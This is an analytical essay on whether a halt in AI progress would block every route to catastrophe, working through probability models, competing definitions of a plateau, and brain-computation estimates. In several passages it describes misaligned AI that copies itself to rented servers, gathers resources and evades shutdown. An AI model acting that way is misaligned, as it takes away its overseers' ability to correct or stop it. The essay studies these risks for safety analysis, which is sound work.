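# Would a plateau in AI capabilities prevent every kind of AI catastrophe?

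## The argument, its premises and the terms it uses

According to the plateau argument, artificial intelligence (AI) will not cause a catastrophe because it will stop improving before it becomes powerful enough to cause one. Someone who makes this argument can still accept that a sufficiently powerful AI system would be dangerous. A sceptic might argue that AI systems improved because companies trained them with more data and more computing power, and that both are running short. The systems would therefore level off near their current abilities, which are useful but often unreliable and far from enough to end the world. On this view, people who worry about AI seizing power, or about terrorists, wars or a slow loss of human control, are all worrying about systems that will never exist.

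A capability plateau is a lasting halt in improvements to what the best AI systems can do, regardless of changes in their price, their number or how widely people use them.

An AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, that together turn an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. During training, a computer repeatedly adjusts those numbers until the outputs score well on a measure the developer chose. Compute is the computing power needed to train and use a model, in practice specialised chips and the electricity to run them. A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given time. Transformative AI is a much more demanding term, meaning AI that would change the world about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. AI that is not transformative could still be dangerous. Sotala, in *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI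 Risk*, argues that capabilities sufficient for a catastrophe could appear anywhere between narrow AI, which does one kind of task, and superintelligence, which would far exceed humans at nearly all tasks.

A catastrophe kills millions of people or does comparable damage. An existential catastrophe ends humanity or permanently removes its control of its future. Authors define these terms slightly differently. *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* (2018), Sotala's summary of his own chapter, sets the threshold for a catastrophe at ten million deaths. In *AI Survival Stories*, which includes a plateau among the ways humanity might survive AI, the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne count a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices as existential, but not a world in which AI holds political power and leaves people a good deal of freedom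 in their private lives. The distinction matters because a person can dismiss one kind of catastrophe and take the other seriously. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of the AI industry, treats human extinction by 2030 as a fantasy but calls the concentration of power in AI companies highly dangerous.

### Four routes to catastrophe

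People who warn about AI catastrophe describe four broad routes to it. One is a misaligned takeover, in which an AI system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and gains enough money, computers or weapons that people can no longer correct it or switch it off. This could happen even if no human wanted it.

In a misuse catastrophe, people use an AI they control to do mass harm. The usual examples are a terrorist group that designs a pathogen with a model's help, and attackers who use a model to break into the computers that run hospitals or power grids.

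In the conflict route, AI upsets the balance of power between countries or within one. In *It’s 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?*, Barak (2026) gives the example of nuclear states that expect AI to make their arsenals obsolete and so have a reason to use them early. He also worries about rulers who turn a democracy into an authoritarian state with AI that will never leak, blow the whistle or resign.

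In gradual disempowerment, AI replaces human participation in the economy, culture and the state without an attack, through one reasonable-looking decision after another, until people have little influence left over any of them. Sotala sketches a version in which companies and governments keep handing over functions despite knowing the risk, because they benefit from doing so. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, calls such risks "accumulative" because smaller, connected disruptions add up until they cross a critical threshold. She contrasts them with the "decisive" risk of an abrupt takeover.

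These routes overlap. Barak guesses that if things go badly, the cause will be what he calls a "hot mess" rather than any single route. Job losses, safety incidents, distrust and international tension, none of them catastrophic alone, would combine into a catastrophe.

### Why one fact could block all four

A case for worry that rests on several routes to catastrophe is disjunctive. It has the form "A or B or C or D", so any one route is enough. According to *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an encyclopedia entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site for the effective altruism movement, a disjunctive disaster is at least as likely as its likeliest cause. A conjunctive disaster requires several conditions to hold together, so it is at most as likely as the least likely condition. Joseph Carlsmith has modelled AI risk as a conjunction of steps, while Nate Soares has modelled it as a disjunction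 of ways to fail. The entry adds that both models are simplifications and that a real disaster can mix the two forms. The case with four routes does so, because any one route is enough but every step in that route must happen.

Some invented numbers show how this affects a sceptic's prospects. Suppose that each of the four routes has a 5% chance of ending in catastrophe and that the routes are independent. (Barak's hot mess is a reason to doubt independence, but assuming it keeps the calculation simple.) The chance that at least one route ends in catastrophe is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 18.5%. If a critic completely refutes the takeover route, most of that risk remains, because the total only falls to 1 − 0.95³, or about 14.3%.

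A defeater is a claim that, if true, removes the support for a conclusion. Most objections to AI risk are defeaters for only one route to catastrophe. Reliable screening of DNA orders, for example, would make an engineered pandemic less likely but would not reduce the risk of war. A common-mode defeater blocks every route at once. The term comes from engineering, where a common-mode failure stops several systems for the same reason. The lifts, lights and door locks in an office block can each fail separately, but if they share one mains cable, cutting it stops them all. Engineers try hard to avoid shared dependencies like this, but a sceptic about AI risk can look for one whose loss would stop the danger. The sceptic's candidate is AI capability, because each of the four chains includes a step at which some AI system is good enough to do the damage.

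How much reassurance this gives depends partly on the residual risk, the probability of catastrophe if AI does plateau. If p is the probability of a plateau, r is the residual risk and q is the probability of catastrophe without a plateau, the total probability of catastrophe is p × r + (1 − p) × q. Suppose q is still 18.5% and p is 50%. If a plateau prevents every catastrophe, r is zero and the total halves to about 9.3%. If r is 10%, the total is about 14.3%, and the sceptic has lowered it no more than the critic who refuted a single route. Even someone certain of a plateau would then still face a 10% risk. So a forecast that AI will stall gives rather little reassurance unless it comes with an argument that r is close to zero.

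### The four premises

People tend to leave much of that second argument unstated, which is normal in debates about AI. Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026), in *Why They Disagree*, used language models to extract the reasoning behind 1,943 conclusions from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast. For 76% of the conclusions, the speaker had left at least one premise unstated. Stated in full, the plateau argument has four premises.

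1. Stall: general AI capability stops rising at some level L.
2. Breadth: no specialised system passes L in a dangerous field.
3. Duration: the stall lasts as long as the danger would.
4. Threshold: every route needs capability above L, and goes on needing it.

Conclusion: no route leads to catastrophe.

The threshold of a route is the lowest AI capability at which that route becomes possible, given the defences, access and prices at the time. If premises 1 to 3 are true, every relevant AI system stays at or below L for the whole period that matters. If premise 4 is also true, every threshold stays above L for the same period, so capability never reaches a threshold. The argument is valid, so any disagreement has to be about the premises.

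Treating L as a single number is a simplification, because capability varies by field. A model can be excellent at finding software flaws and poor at planning a laboratory experiment. Some sceptics argue that if intelligence has many dimensions, talk of "superintelligence" is confused. Sotala answers that an AI system need not excel in every dimension to be dangerous, only in the ones that matter, and he lists social manipulation, cyberwarfare and biological warfare as candidates. It is safer to read L as a set of levels, one for each field, and to compare each level with that field's thresholds.

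The conclusion follows only if all four premises are true. Without the stall, for example, models keep improving until a misaligned one can copy itself to rented servers, earn the money to pay for them and evade every attempt to shut it down.

A less obvious problem is breadth, since a plateau in general-purpose models may not extend to specialized ones. For example, chatbots and coding assistants could level off for good while a biology laboratory trains a model only on viral genomes. That model couldn't hold a conversation, but it could design a pathogen that no general model could, and someone could steal the model.

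The argument requires the plateau to last. If progress halted in 2027 and a new training method restarted it in 2045, the eighteen-year delay would be valuable, but it would not rule out a takeover in 2050. The premise is a strong one, and sceptics about present-day AI do not always accept it. Marcus, who thinks machines are not trying to take over and will not be any time soon, still says of superintelligence that it is "presumably true eventually". Cappelen and colleagues make the related point that familiar complaints, such as the shortage of human-written training data, may be better evidence about the next few decades than about the next few millennia.

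The threshold premise can fail in two ways. First, a route might need no capability above L. Governments could hand over welfare decisions, policing and budgets to systems no better than existing ones because they are cheap, and later find that nobody is left who could take the work back. Second, the threshold might start above L and fall below it while AI capabilities stay the same, for example if a country lets its disease surveillance decay, or if running a model becomes so cheap that a criminal group can afford a hundred thousand copies. Sotala notes that the level of biological capability that would pose a major risk depends on how good the world's biological defences are, and that whoever commands a nuclear arsenal could start a world war with ordinary human intelligence. In a footnote, Cappelen and colleagues describe a borderline case in which a weak AI system adds only a little to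 the abilities of a very strong terrorist organisation, but enough for it to cause a catastrophe. Whether one blames the AI or the organisation makes no difference to premise 4, since the threshold in that case was low.

Barak's hot mess is also a problem for premise 4, because someone might check the four routes separately, find that each needs AI better than L, and overlook a combination of lesser harms that does not need it.

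The sceptic's argument works only if all four premises are true. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. The remaining 59% is the chance that at least one premise is false, not the chance of catastrophe, because people may still be safe for some other reason, such as good defences or AI systems that behave as intended. But anyone who relies on the plateau argument alone needs high confidence in all four premises, and most of the attention goes to premise 1.

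The premises also call for different kinds of evidence. Koçak and colleagues found that optimists and pessimists about existential risk disagree about forecasts and about causes and effects, but seldom about current facts. The stall, breadth and duration premises are forecasts. Charts of AI progress cannot settle the threshold premise, which is mainly a causal claim about what people or machines can bring about with a given level of AI, combined with a forecast that this will not change.

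### The lowest level at which AI could now stall

Present-day AI does set a minimum for L, because AI cannot level off below what it can already do. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures this with the time horizon: the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In November, its researchers Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new tests of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a figure from The Information: recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. The models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated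 Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Researchers at the AI company Anthropic use its models mostly as assistants and not as replacements, according to another METR study described in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, thinks that even the working-week figure is misleading. He cites data from inside OpenAI and Google in which AI handles far shorter tasks in real, messy work than in tests with a clear right answer. These data are a fair reason to set the minimum for L below the headline figure, though probably less so for tasks with a clear test of success, such as breaking into a computer. Naam still calls AI's real-world capabilities impressive, and they would remain in use if progress stalled tomorrow, so premise 4 has to hold for AI at least that good.

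## Two ways to define a plateau

Premise 4 needs no testing under some definitions of a plateau. If a plateau is defined by danger, it means that AI never becomes powerful enough to destroy humanity. If it is defined by level, it means that AI stops at a level of ability that could be described in advance, such as that of the best systems of 2026. Two people can therefore both forecast a plateau and mean quite different things.

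Suppose a riverside town asks two forecasters about floods. The first promises that the river will never rise high enough to flood the town. If she is right, the town stays dry, but she can't justify her promise from rainfall records alone, because she also needs to know the height of the lowest levee. The second promises only that the water will stay below four metres. Rainfall records may well justify that promise, and anyone can check it with a gauge, but someone still has to measure the levees to find out whether the town will stay dry.

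The danger definition makes premise 4 true automatically, because a halt at a level high enough for one of the routes would not count as a plateau. Any doubt about premise 4 then becomes doubt about premise 1. To be confident of a plateau, a sceptic has to know how hard it is to make a pathogen and how well institutions cope with automation, as well as whether AI progress is slowing. Under the level definition, premise 1 is only a claim about AI progress, and premise 4 could still be false.

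Either definition is legitimate, but switching between them partway through an argument is a mistake. Someone might argue from a shortage of training data that AI will level off near its present ability, then conclude that humanity is safe because a plateau is safe by definition.

### A plateau defined by danger

Cappelen and colleagues use the danger definition. They start from the argument that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that, if they do, they will destroy humanity. "Extremely powerful" means having the capabilities needed to threaten humanity's survival at some point in the next few thousand years. In a plateau, AI never becomes that powerful, either because the science is too difficult (a technical plateau) or because humanity bans the research (a cultural plateau). The boundary between the two is blurry, and in a footnote they let readers decide how to classify a case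 where AI research fails for lack of funding.

Sceptics who predict a plateau usually mean a technical one. A cultural plateau would require governments to agree that AI is a grave threat, give up its benefits and trust their rivals to do the same. People who expect AI progress to stall anyway have little reason to ask for that.

The paper stipulates that a technical plateau rules out AI powerful enough to destroy humanity, either by going rogue or in the hands of terrorists. The claim that there is a technical plateau is therefore very strong. Even a proof that no AI will ever outwit a government would not establish it, because a much weaker system might still help someone design a virus.

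The definition can also mislead a reader who forgets it. *Defending Alignment*, Svarc's commentary on the paper, takes "AI destroys humanity" to mean that people develop extremely powerful AI and that this development is in some non-trivial way responsible for humanity's destruction. If "extremely powerful" just means "powerful enough to destroy humanity", requiring that the AI be extremely powerful adds almost nothing. But a reader who pictures a superhuman machine will conclude that weaker AI cannot destroy humanity, which is a substantive claim that needs an argument.

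Cappelen and colleagues raise three challenges to a technical plateau:

1. AI systems of roughly human ability could do AI research, and each improvement would then speed up the next.
2. Superintelligence may be unnecessary, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of weapons and much of the economy could be dangerous enough.
3. Human-level AI looks achievable, because models have improved predictably with more compute and have gained new abilities as they grew.

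The challenges from self-improvement and from past progress are about how far AI will advance, so they are objections to any forecast of a stall, on either definition. The challenge from large numbers is that AI would still be dangerous even if it stopped at the human level. On the level definition, that is an objection to premise 4. Cappelen and colleagues can treat it as an objection to the plateau itself only because, on their definition, a halt at a dangerous level is not a plateau.

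Even under their definition, AI too weak to destroy humanity might still help someone kill fifty million people. The authors say readers who care about catastrophes can substitute them for the destruction of humanity throughout. But then "extremely powerful" has to mean powerful enough to kill millions, which makes a technical plateau less plausible.

### Multiplying the chances of failure

Technical plateau and cultural plateau are the first two of the paper's four layers of safety. The third is alignment, in which powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity. The fourth is oversight, in which people reliably detect and disable AI whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity. Humanity perishes only if every layer fails, so the authors calculate the probability of that outcome by multiplying together the probability that each layer fails given that all the earlier ones have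 failed.

Their "moderate optimist" gives each of the four layers a 50% chance of working if the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 6.25%. Their "alignment fan" gives a technical plateau a 10% chance, a cultural plateau 20%, alignment 50% and oversight 40%. The chance of destruction is then 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6, or 21.6%.

If the technical plateau holds, it adds no risk to the calculation. So if the alignment fan came to think a technical plateau was 90% likely instead of 10%, her estimate would drop from 21.6% to 2.4%. But for that she has to be 90% sure that AI will never be dangerous enough by any route the definition covers, not just that progress will stop.

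Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, accepts the formula but doubts that someone with no information should put 50% on every layer. The best tools for overseeing powerful AI will probably be other AI systems, which help only if they are aligned. Oversight matters only after alignment has failed, so those tools would no longer help. If they make up half of all possible oversight, the chance that oversight works falls from 50% to 25%, and the chance of destruction rises from 6.25% to about 9.4%. (Grossi calls this an increase of roughly 33%, but it is 50%.) If a ban on research also counts as a form of oversight, that method has already failed too, and the chance of destruction rises to 10.4%.

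The risk estimate can just as easily go down. Cappelen and colleagues suggest adding a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of. If that layer has a 50% chance, the risk halves to about 3.1%. If it instead contains four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk is 0.39%. Estimates based on the same ignorance now range from 0.39% to 10.4%, and Grossi concludes that the probability of doom has a definite value only relative to some assumption about the unknown stories. I think that is right about the totals, but the multiplication is still useful for seeing how one belief bears on another.

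Grossi also describes how an attempted plateau could make things worse. He argues that after accidents such as Chernobyl, funding for nuclear research dried up and the world was left running older, less safe reactors. If a scare about AI cut research in the same way and powerful AI arrived anyway, oversight methods might be out of date. So if AI doesn't plateau, the risk depends partly on whether people spent the preceding years expecting it to.

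### Risks that build up slowly

In another commentary, the philosopher Kate Vredenburgh objects that some risks would remain after a technical plateau. She draws on Kasirzadeh's idea of accumulative risk and compares it to a financial crisis, which no single powerful bank causes. Over decades of deregulation, banks held less and less cash in reserve. Because a bank that ran short could borrow from another, failures stayed small for a long time and did not prompt stricter rules. Eventually reserves were so low that a shock the system would earlier have absorbed could bring it down.

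AI could weaken institutions in a similar way if companies, ministries and armies all came to depend on connected AI systems without suitable safeguards. The danger would come from how widely people used the systems and how tightly they connected them, and both could keep increasing after the systems stopped improving.

In a reply published in December 2025, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne consider a case in which relatively weak AI leads to human extinction over hundreds of years. They say this would not be a technical plateau under their definition, because the AI was powerful enough to cause extinction given enough time.

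The reply is consistent, but it makes a technical plateau, which was supposed to be a scientific barrier, depend on institutions as well. If the same AI models were never improved again, that would count as a plateau in a world that kept its institutions resilient, but not in one that let them decay. People couldn't tell the two worlds apart from any chart of AI progress, and they might have to wait centuries to find out which one they lived in. Evidence that AI research is running out of data or money therefore supports a technical plateau much less than it seems to.

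The reply also fits poorly with the rest of the model. If weak AI counts as extremely powerful, the next layers that could save humanity are a ban, alignment and oversight. But alignment and oversight deal with AI whose goals would lead it to destroy humanity, and in a slow institutional collapse every system might do exactly what its owner wanted. Vredenburgh addresses this kind of collapse more directly by proposing to monitor how resilient social systems are, much as central banks use stress tests to see whether a bank would survive a shock.

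Cappelen and colleagues concede another gap. The United States and China might fight a nuclear war because of a race to build AI, even if neither ever built powerful AI. Leaving this out is reasonable for their purpose, which is to classify the ways humanity survives AI, but a sceptic who argues that a plateau would block all four routes has to account for it. Cappelen and colleagues also agree with another critic, Leonard Dung, that their method gives an upper bound on the risk because it may overlook ways to survive. At best, that bound covers only destruction by extremely powerful AI, so the risk of such wars would have to be added to it.

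The choice of definition also affects what people should do. Cappelen and colleagues say that humanity would need to do very little to avoid doom if AI reached a technical plateau. That is true if a plateau is defined by danger. But a government that saw only that AI progress had flattened would be wrong to do so little, because AI could still be dangerous.

### A plateau defined by level

*Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a plateau defined by level in a scenario called "Progress Stalls". It rates AI on nine abilities from 1 to 5, where 5 is roughly human level. In the scenario, AI in 2030 still scores 3 for language, creativity, knowledge and vision, and 2 for problem solving, social interaction, critical thinking and the two physical abilities. It succeeds about half the time on software tasks that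 take an expert four hours, but on real websites it manages only tasks of about four minutes.

They compare AI progress to the speed of passenger aircraft, which rose quickly from 1930 to 1960 and then levelled off at about 500 knots. Even a correct forecast of speed would not have shown how many people would fly. Similarly, in "Progress Stalls", companies keep finding new uses for AI and more people adopt it. In one variant, general progress stalls but narrow tools improve, including design tools for biology, so premise 1 would be true but premise 2 might be false.

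Defining a plateau by a described level of capability has the advantage that the description can turn out to be wrong. The OECD paper, published in February 2026, uses information up to October 2025 and sets its four-hour figure by doubling what AI could do in the studies then available. By February 2026, the best models could already complete software tasks of about 12 hours half the time, according to METR figures cited in the UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026). Progress could still stall, but on software it would now have to stall at a higher level than the one in the scenario, and anyone who judged the lower level safe would have to check whether the higher one is too.

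The British report also has a slow scenario, "Slow Burn", in which progress slows after 2028 because compute and good data run short and existing designs reach their limits. AI gets the lowest capability score, 1 out of 5, but the report says even that score means systems "substantially more capable than those available today". These systems write nearly all code and outperform experts in cybersecurity, though they still struggle with open-ended work. Another scenario, "Open Frontier", has the same score and an almost identical description of what AI can do, but the world around it is different.

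| Score in 2030, from 1 to 5 | Slow Burn | Open Frontier |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 |
| Wide access to the best models | 3 | 5 |
| Security | 4 | 2 |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 |
| Job displacement | 1 | 3 |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 |

In Slow Burn, defences generally keep pace with attackers. In Open Frontier, the models that anyone can download are nearly as good as the best private ones, and criminals use AI to run cyber campaigns lasting weeks. Operators sometimes lose control of AI systems, which then gather resources and evade shutdown.

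These scenarios are invented, and the Government Office for Science does not estimate how likely they are, so they cannot show how large the risk would be. But experts reviewed them for plausibility and coherence, and evidently found nothing incoherent in weak progress combined with poor security. If the experts are right, knowing the level at which AI stops improving is not enough to work out the remaining risk.

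### The residual risk under each definition

The two definitions treat the doubt differently in the earlier formula for the total probability of catastrophe, p × r + (1 − p) × q. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of a plateau (p) is 90% and the risk without one (q) is 20%. If the residual risk with a plateau (r) is zero, the total is 0.1 × 0.2, or 2%. If r is 2%, the total is 0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 0.2, or 3.8%. Even a 2% residual risk nearly doubles the total, because it applies in the 90% of cases where AI plateaus.

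Suppose this 2% arises because nine out of ten level plateaus stop safely below every threshold and the tenth stops above one, where the risk is 20%, the same as without a plateau. Someone who uses the danger definition would not count the tenth as a plateau. For her, the chance of a plateau is 0.9 × 0.9, or 81%, and r is zero. The remaining 19% carries a risk of 20%, so the total is still 3.8%. She has removed the residual risk from her formula by lowering p, which doesn't make humanity any safer.

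She gets the wrong total only if she combines the 90%, which was the estimated probability that AI would stop improving, with an r of zero, which is true only of plateaus that are safe by definition. That gives 2%, a little over half the true figure. More evidence of a stall increases the relative error. If p rises to 99% on the level definition, the correct total falls to about 2.2%, while the mistaken calculation gives 0.2%.

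## The human brain and the idea of a permanent ceiling

Premise 3, duration, requires a stall to last as long as the danger would. A permanent ceiling on what machines can do would guarantee that if it were low enough. The human brain is the main evidence against a ceiling below the human level, and the argument from it has four steps.

1. A brain is a physical system and obeys the same laws as other matter.
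2. Human brains produce general intelligence. The same organ can learn to farm, prove theorems or run a government, and it uses only about 20 watts, a third of what an old 60-watt light bulb used.
3. No known law restricts this ability to things that are born rather than built.
4. So, as far as anyone knows, physics does not keep machines below human level.

The human brain shows that human-level intelligence is physically possible. Birds similarly showed that things heavier than air can fly, but people watched birds for thousands of years before anyone built an aeroplane.

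Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, gives two versions of the argument. In the emulation version, the brain is a machine, people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its approximate behaviour, and such a simulation would be human-level AI. In the evolutionary version, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it faster. Chalmers admits that evolution may have needed enormous luck. This is hard to rule out, because anyone able to ask the question must live on a planet where intelligence evolved, however unlikely that was. The emulation version doesn't depend on how likely intelligence was to evolve.

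Both versions conclude that there will be human-level AI "absent defeaters". Chalmers uses "defeater" in a narrower sense than in the plateau argument, to mean something that stops people or machines from using their ability to create intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war, a loss of interest or a ban. He deliberately does not define it as anything that might prevent superintelligence, because that would make his conclusion nearly trivial. A technical plateau would therefore mean that one of his premises was false, rather than count as a defeater.

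His timescale is also loose, since he takes "before long" to mean within centuries. In 2010 he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he thought it more likely than not before 2100.

### How much computation would match a brain

Even if a machine could match the brain in principle, it might need more computing power than anyone could build. For *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), Carlsmith consulted more than 30 experts about how much would be enough. He measures computing power in FLOP/s, the number of additions, subtractions, multiplications or divisions a computer performs each second.

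Carlsmith gives most weight to a method that counts signals between neurons, which he explains in a shorter companion piece, *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes* (2020). The brain has roughly 10¹¹ neurons, joined by 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵ connections called synapses. If each neuron fires between 0.1 and 1 times a second, signals cross synapses 10¹³ to 10¹⁵ times a second. He allows 1 to 100 operations for each crossing, which gives a total of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. His other methods give a wider range.

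| Method | What it starts from | FLOP/s for a whole brain |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanistic | Signals between neurons | 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (visual cortex) | Software that recognises images | 10¹³ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Functional (retina) | Neural networks that predict the retina's output | 10¹⁶ to 10²⁰ |
| Communication | How much information the brain moves around | From under 10¹⁴ to 3 × 10¹⁷ |
| Limit | The least energy needed to erase information | About 7 × 10²¹ at most, on 20 watts |

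The last figure is not a strict upper bound, because the brain may not work anything like a computer doing arithmetic. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough for the task, and he puts the chance that it needs more than 10²¹ FLOP/s at under 10%. These are one person's judgements, and he warns that the experts who agreed to talk to him may have favoured low estimates.

When Carlsmith wrote, a leading AI chip performed about 10¹⁴ FLOP/s. Nvidia rates its H100, a 2022 chip still in wide use, at about 10¹⁵ for the kind of arithmetic AI models mostly use, drawing up to 700 watts. So on Carlsmith's central estimate, one H100 performs enough operations to match a brain, though it uses up to 35 times the power. If matching a brain took 10¹⁷ FLOP/s, it would require 100 chips and 70 kilowatts. If it took 10²¹, it would require a million chips and 700 megawatts, about the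 output of a large power station. That would be extremely expensive but physically possible.

The comparison covers only the number of operations. A real system also needs enough memory and must move data quickly enough to keep its chips busy. Above all, it needs the right software, which Carlsmith says may be very hard to create. In machine learning, software comes from training, which takes far more computation than running the result. One image classifier he cites needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train, a billion times as many.

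A similar calculation for a person suggests that AI models don't fall short of people for lack of computation. Someone aged about 32 has lived for a billion seconds, so at Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ operations a second, their brain has performed about 10²⁴ operations. Several companies have trained models with more than ten times that number, and those models still fail at some things that most adults can do. If the estimate is roughly right, the gap must lie in the design of the models or in what they learn from.

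### Why the human level is not a natural stopping point

The human brain proves only that intelligence can reach the human level, but there are good reasons to think higher levels are possible. Chalmers says it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to hit an upper limit. Carlsmith lists constraints on the brain that have little to do with thinking: it must fit inside a skull, run on food and grow from a small genome, and evolution could only modify earlier brains, not start from scratch.

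Many of these constraints don't apply to machines. The fastest nerve fibres carry signals at around 100 metres a second, whereas light in an optical fibre travels about two million times faster. A computer can fill a building. A surgeon's skill takes more than a decade to acquire and is lost when she retires, but an engineer can copy a trained model in minutes. If further training improves one copy, its developer can give the improvement to all the others. A ceiling exactly at human level would therefore limit how capable each copy is, but not how fast the copies run or how many there are.

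Chalmers considers diminishing returns the most serious of the obstacles that lie in intelligence itself. Suppose that a machine 10% more intelligent than its designers can build one only 5% better than itself, which builds one 2.5% better, and so on. The gains would never stop, but intelligence would level off about 21% above that of the original designers. Chalmers points out that a large increase in speed would still bring some of the effects of an intelligence explosion.

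Physics does set a ceiling on computation. But for a computer running on as much power as the brain, Carlsmith's table puts the limit at about 7 × 10²¹ operations a second, which is seven million times his central estimate for the brain.

### A proof that learning is intractable

van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, accept that human thought may be a form of computation but claim to prove that nobody can create it in practice by training a machine on data. They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, with perfect examples of how people behave in different situations. She can use any learning method, including ones that nobody has invented yet. She only has to find, with some non-negligible chance of success, a program that behaves as a person might slightly more often than random guessing would.

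According to their theorem, even this is intractable, which means the work grows impossibly fast as situations become more complicated. If the number of steps doubled with every extra bit needed to describe a situation, a description of 300 bits, less than 40 characters of text, would take about 2 × 10⁹⁰ steps. That is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Adding more chips would therefore barely help if the theorem applied to real AI.

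The proof works by contradiction. It uses a puzzle in which someone receives a stream of questions with yes-or-no answers and is promised that either a short program predicts every answer or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss. An earlier theorem established that no fast method can tell these cases apart. If Dr Ingenia had a fast learning method, she could run it on the puzzle and check whether the resulting program predicted answers noticeably better than a coin toss. That would give her a fast way to tell the cases apart, which contradicts the theorem, so her method cannot exist.

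In *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, Guerzhoy (2024) objects that the proof swaps one kind of data for another. The answers in the puzzle can follow any pattern a computer can generate quickly, including one scrambled by a cryptographic code. Human behaviour is much more orderly. People's chess moves, for example, follow the rules of chess. A method could therefore learn human behaviour well and still fail on scrambled data. The proof shows only that no method learns every pattern, which computer scientists had known for decades. Guerzhoy adds that the same reasoning would imply that a computer cannot learn to tell dark pictures from light ones, an easy task.

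People can carry out scrambling procedures with pen and paper, which might seem to rescue the theorem, but Guerzhoy answers that such a procedure may be easy to learn if the training data includes the intermediate steps or a program for it. If someone deliberately hides the secret key, nobody could predict the output, but that is not an interesting limit on AI. He also stresses that learning methods have inductive biases, built-in leanings towards some patterns over others, and that the right bias can make a hopeless search manageable. He does not claim to have proved that human-like AI is achievable.

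His objection defeats the proof as it stands. Children also learn to behave like people within a couple of decades. A defender of the theorem could reply that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years preparing their brains, but that would make the task very slow, not impossible. Van Rooij and colleagues apply their conclusion to systems built within "the next few decades or so", so it doesn't establish a permanent plateau. Their conclusion is also about whether machines behave like people, and an AI system could be dangerous without doing so, just as a chess program can beat every human with moves that no human would choose.

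### Complex systems, bodies and biology

Landgrebe and Smith go further in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), arguing that mathematics cannot model the brain and nervous system well enough for a computer to reproduce intelligence. The brain and nervous system form a complex system whose parts keep changing how they affect one another and which constantly exchanges energy with its surroundings, so its past is a poor guide to its future. Forecasters struggle to predict the weather more than about two weeks ahead even though they know the equations, and nobody has the equations for a brain. Landgrebe and Smith conclude that a computer will never match a human mind, because it can run only what someone can express mathematically.

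This is a serious objection to the emulation argument. A related objection, from an essay in The New Atlantis, is that nobody can simulate a brain without knowing which of its physical properties they can safely leave out. But a simulation doesn't have to predict a particular brain. A climate model cannot predict whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next year, yet it produces realistic Parisian weather. Likewise, an artificial mind would only have to behave as some intelligent person might. Also, not every method requires a model of the brain. Evolution produced human intelligence without one, and developers train AI models without writing down equations for thought.

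Other critics think that intelligence depends on a body, because people learn what words such as "heavy" mean by lifting things. If so, AI may need robots, which would make progress slower and more expensive but not impossible. Others tie thought to brain processes that ordinary computers lack. The physicist Roger Penrose, for example, appeals to quantum processes that no algorithm can capture. Chalmers replies that people could build a machine that uses those processes too. John Searle objects that a perfect imitation of a person might still lack a mind. Chalmers sets this aside by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, which is also what matters for catastrophe. The remaining possibility is that something non-physical guides the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this but does not think the question is entirely settled.

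The biological view could still support a very long plateau. If only living tissue can do some kinds of thinking, digital computers might have a permanent ceiling even though machines in general do not. However, the week-long tasks that existing models already complete evidently don't require living tissue.

Others besides Sotala have answered the objection that intelligence is not one quantity on which machines and people can be ranked. Cappelen and colleagues note a reply, which they credit to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, that a being with exactly a human's thoughts, but a trillion times faster, would be superintelligent in a clear sense. Chalmers avoids the general concept of intelligence. His argument needs only one ability, such as programming, that helps to create systems with more of the same ability, and a link between that ability and others that people care about. He calls the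 strength of this link an open question. It may be weak, so programming could improve greatly while political judgement hardly improved. But that would not help a sceptic, who needs a lasting ceiling on every dangerous ability.

### Ten years or a thousand

A permanent ceiling below human level is therefore unlikely. But this does not show when machines will pass that level in every field, or whether current training methods can get them there. AI progress could easily stall for ten years without contradicting anything known about the brain.

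Suppose the chance that somebody finds a way past a stall is the same every year. For the stall to have a 90% chance of lasting ten years, that yearly chance has to be about 1%, and for it to have the same chance of lasting a thousand years, about 0.01%. At 1% a year, the chance of a thousand-year stall is roughly one in 23,000. In reality the yearly chance would change over time. It might fall if investors and researchers lost interest, or rise as computers became cheaper. Chalmers describes the history of AI as a series of optimistic predictions followed by disappointment, but each time researchers eventually made progress again.

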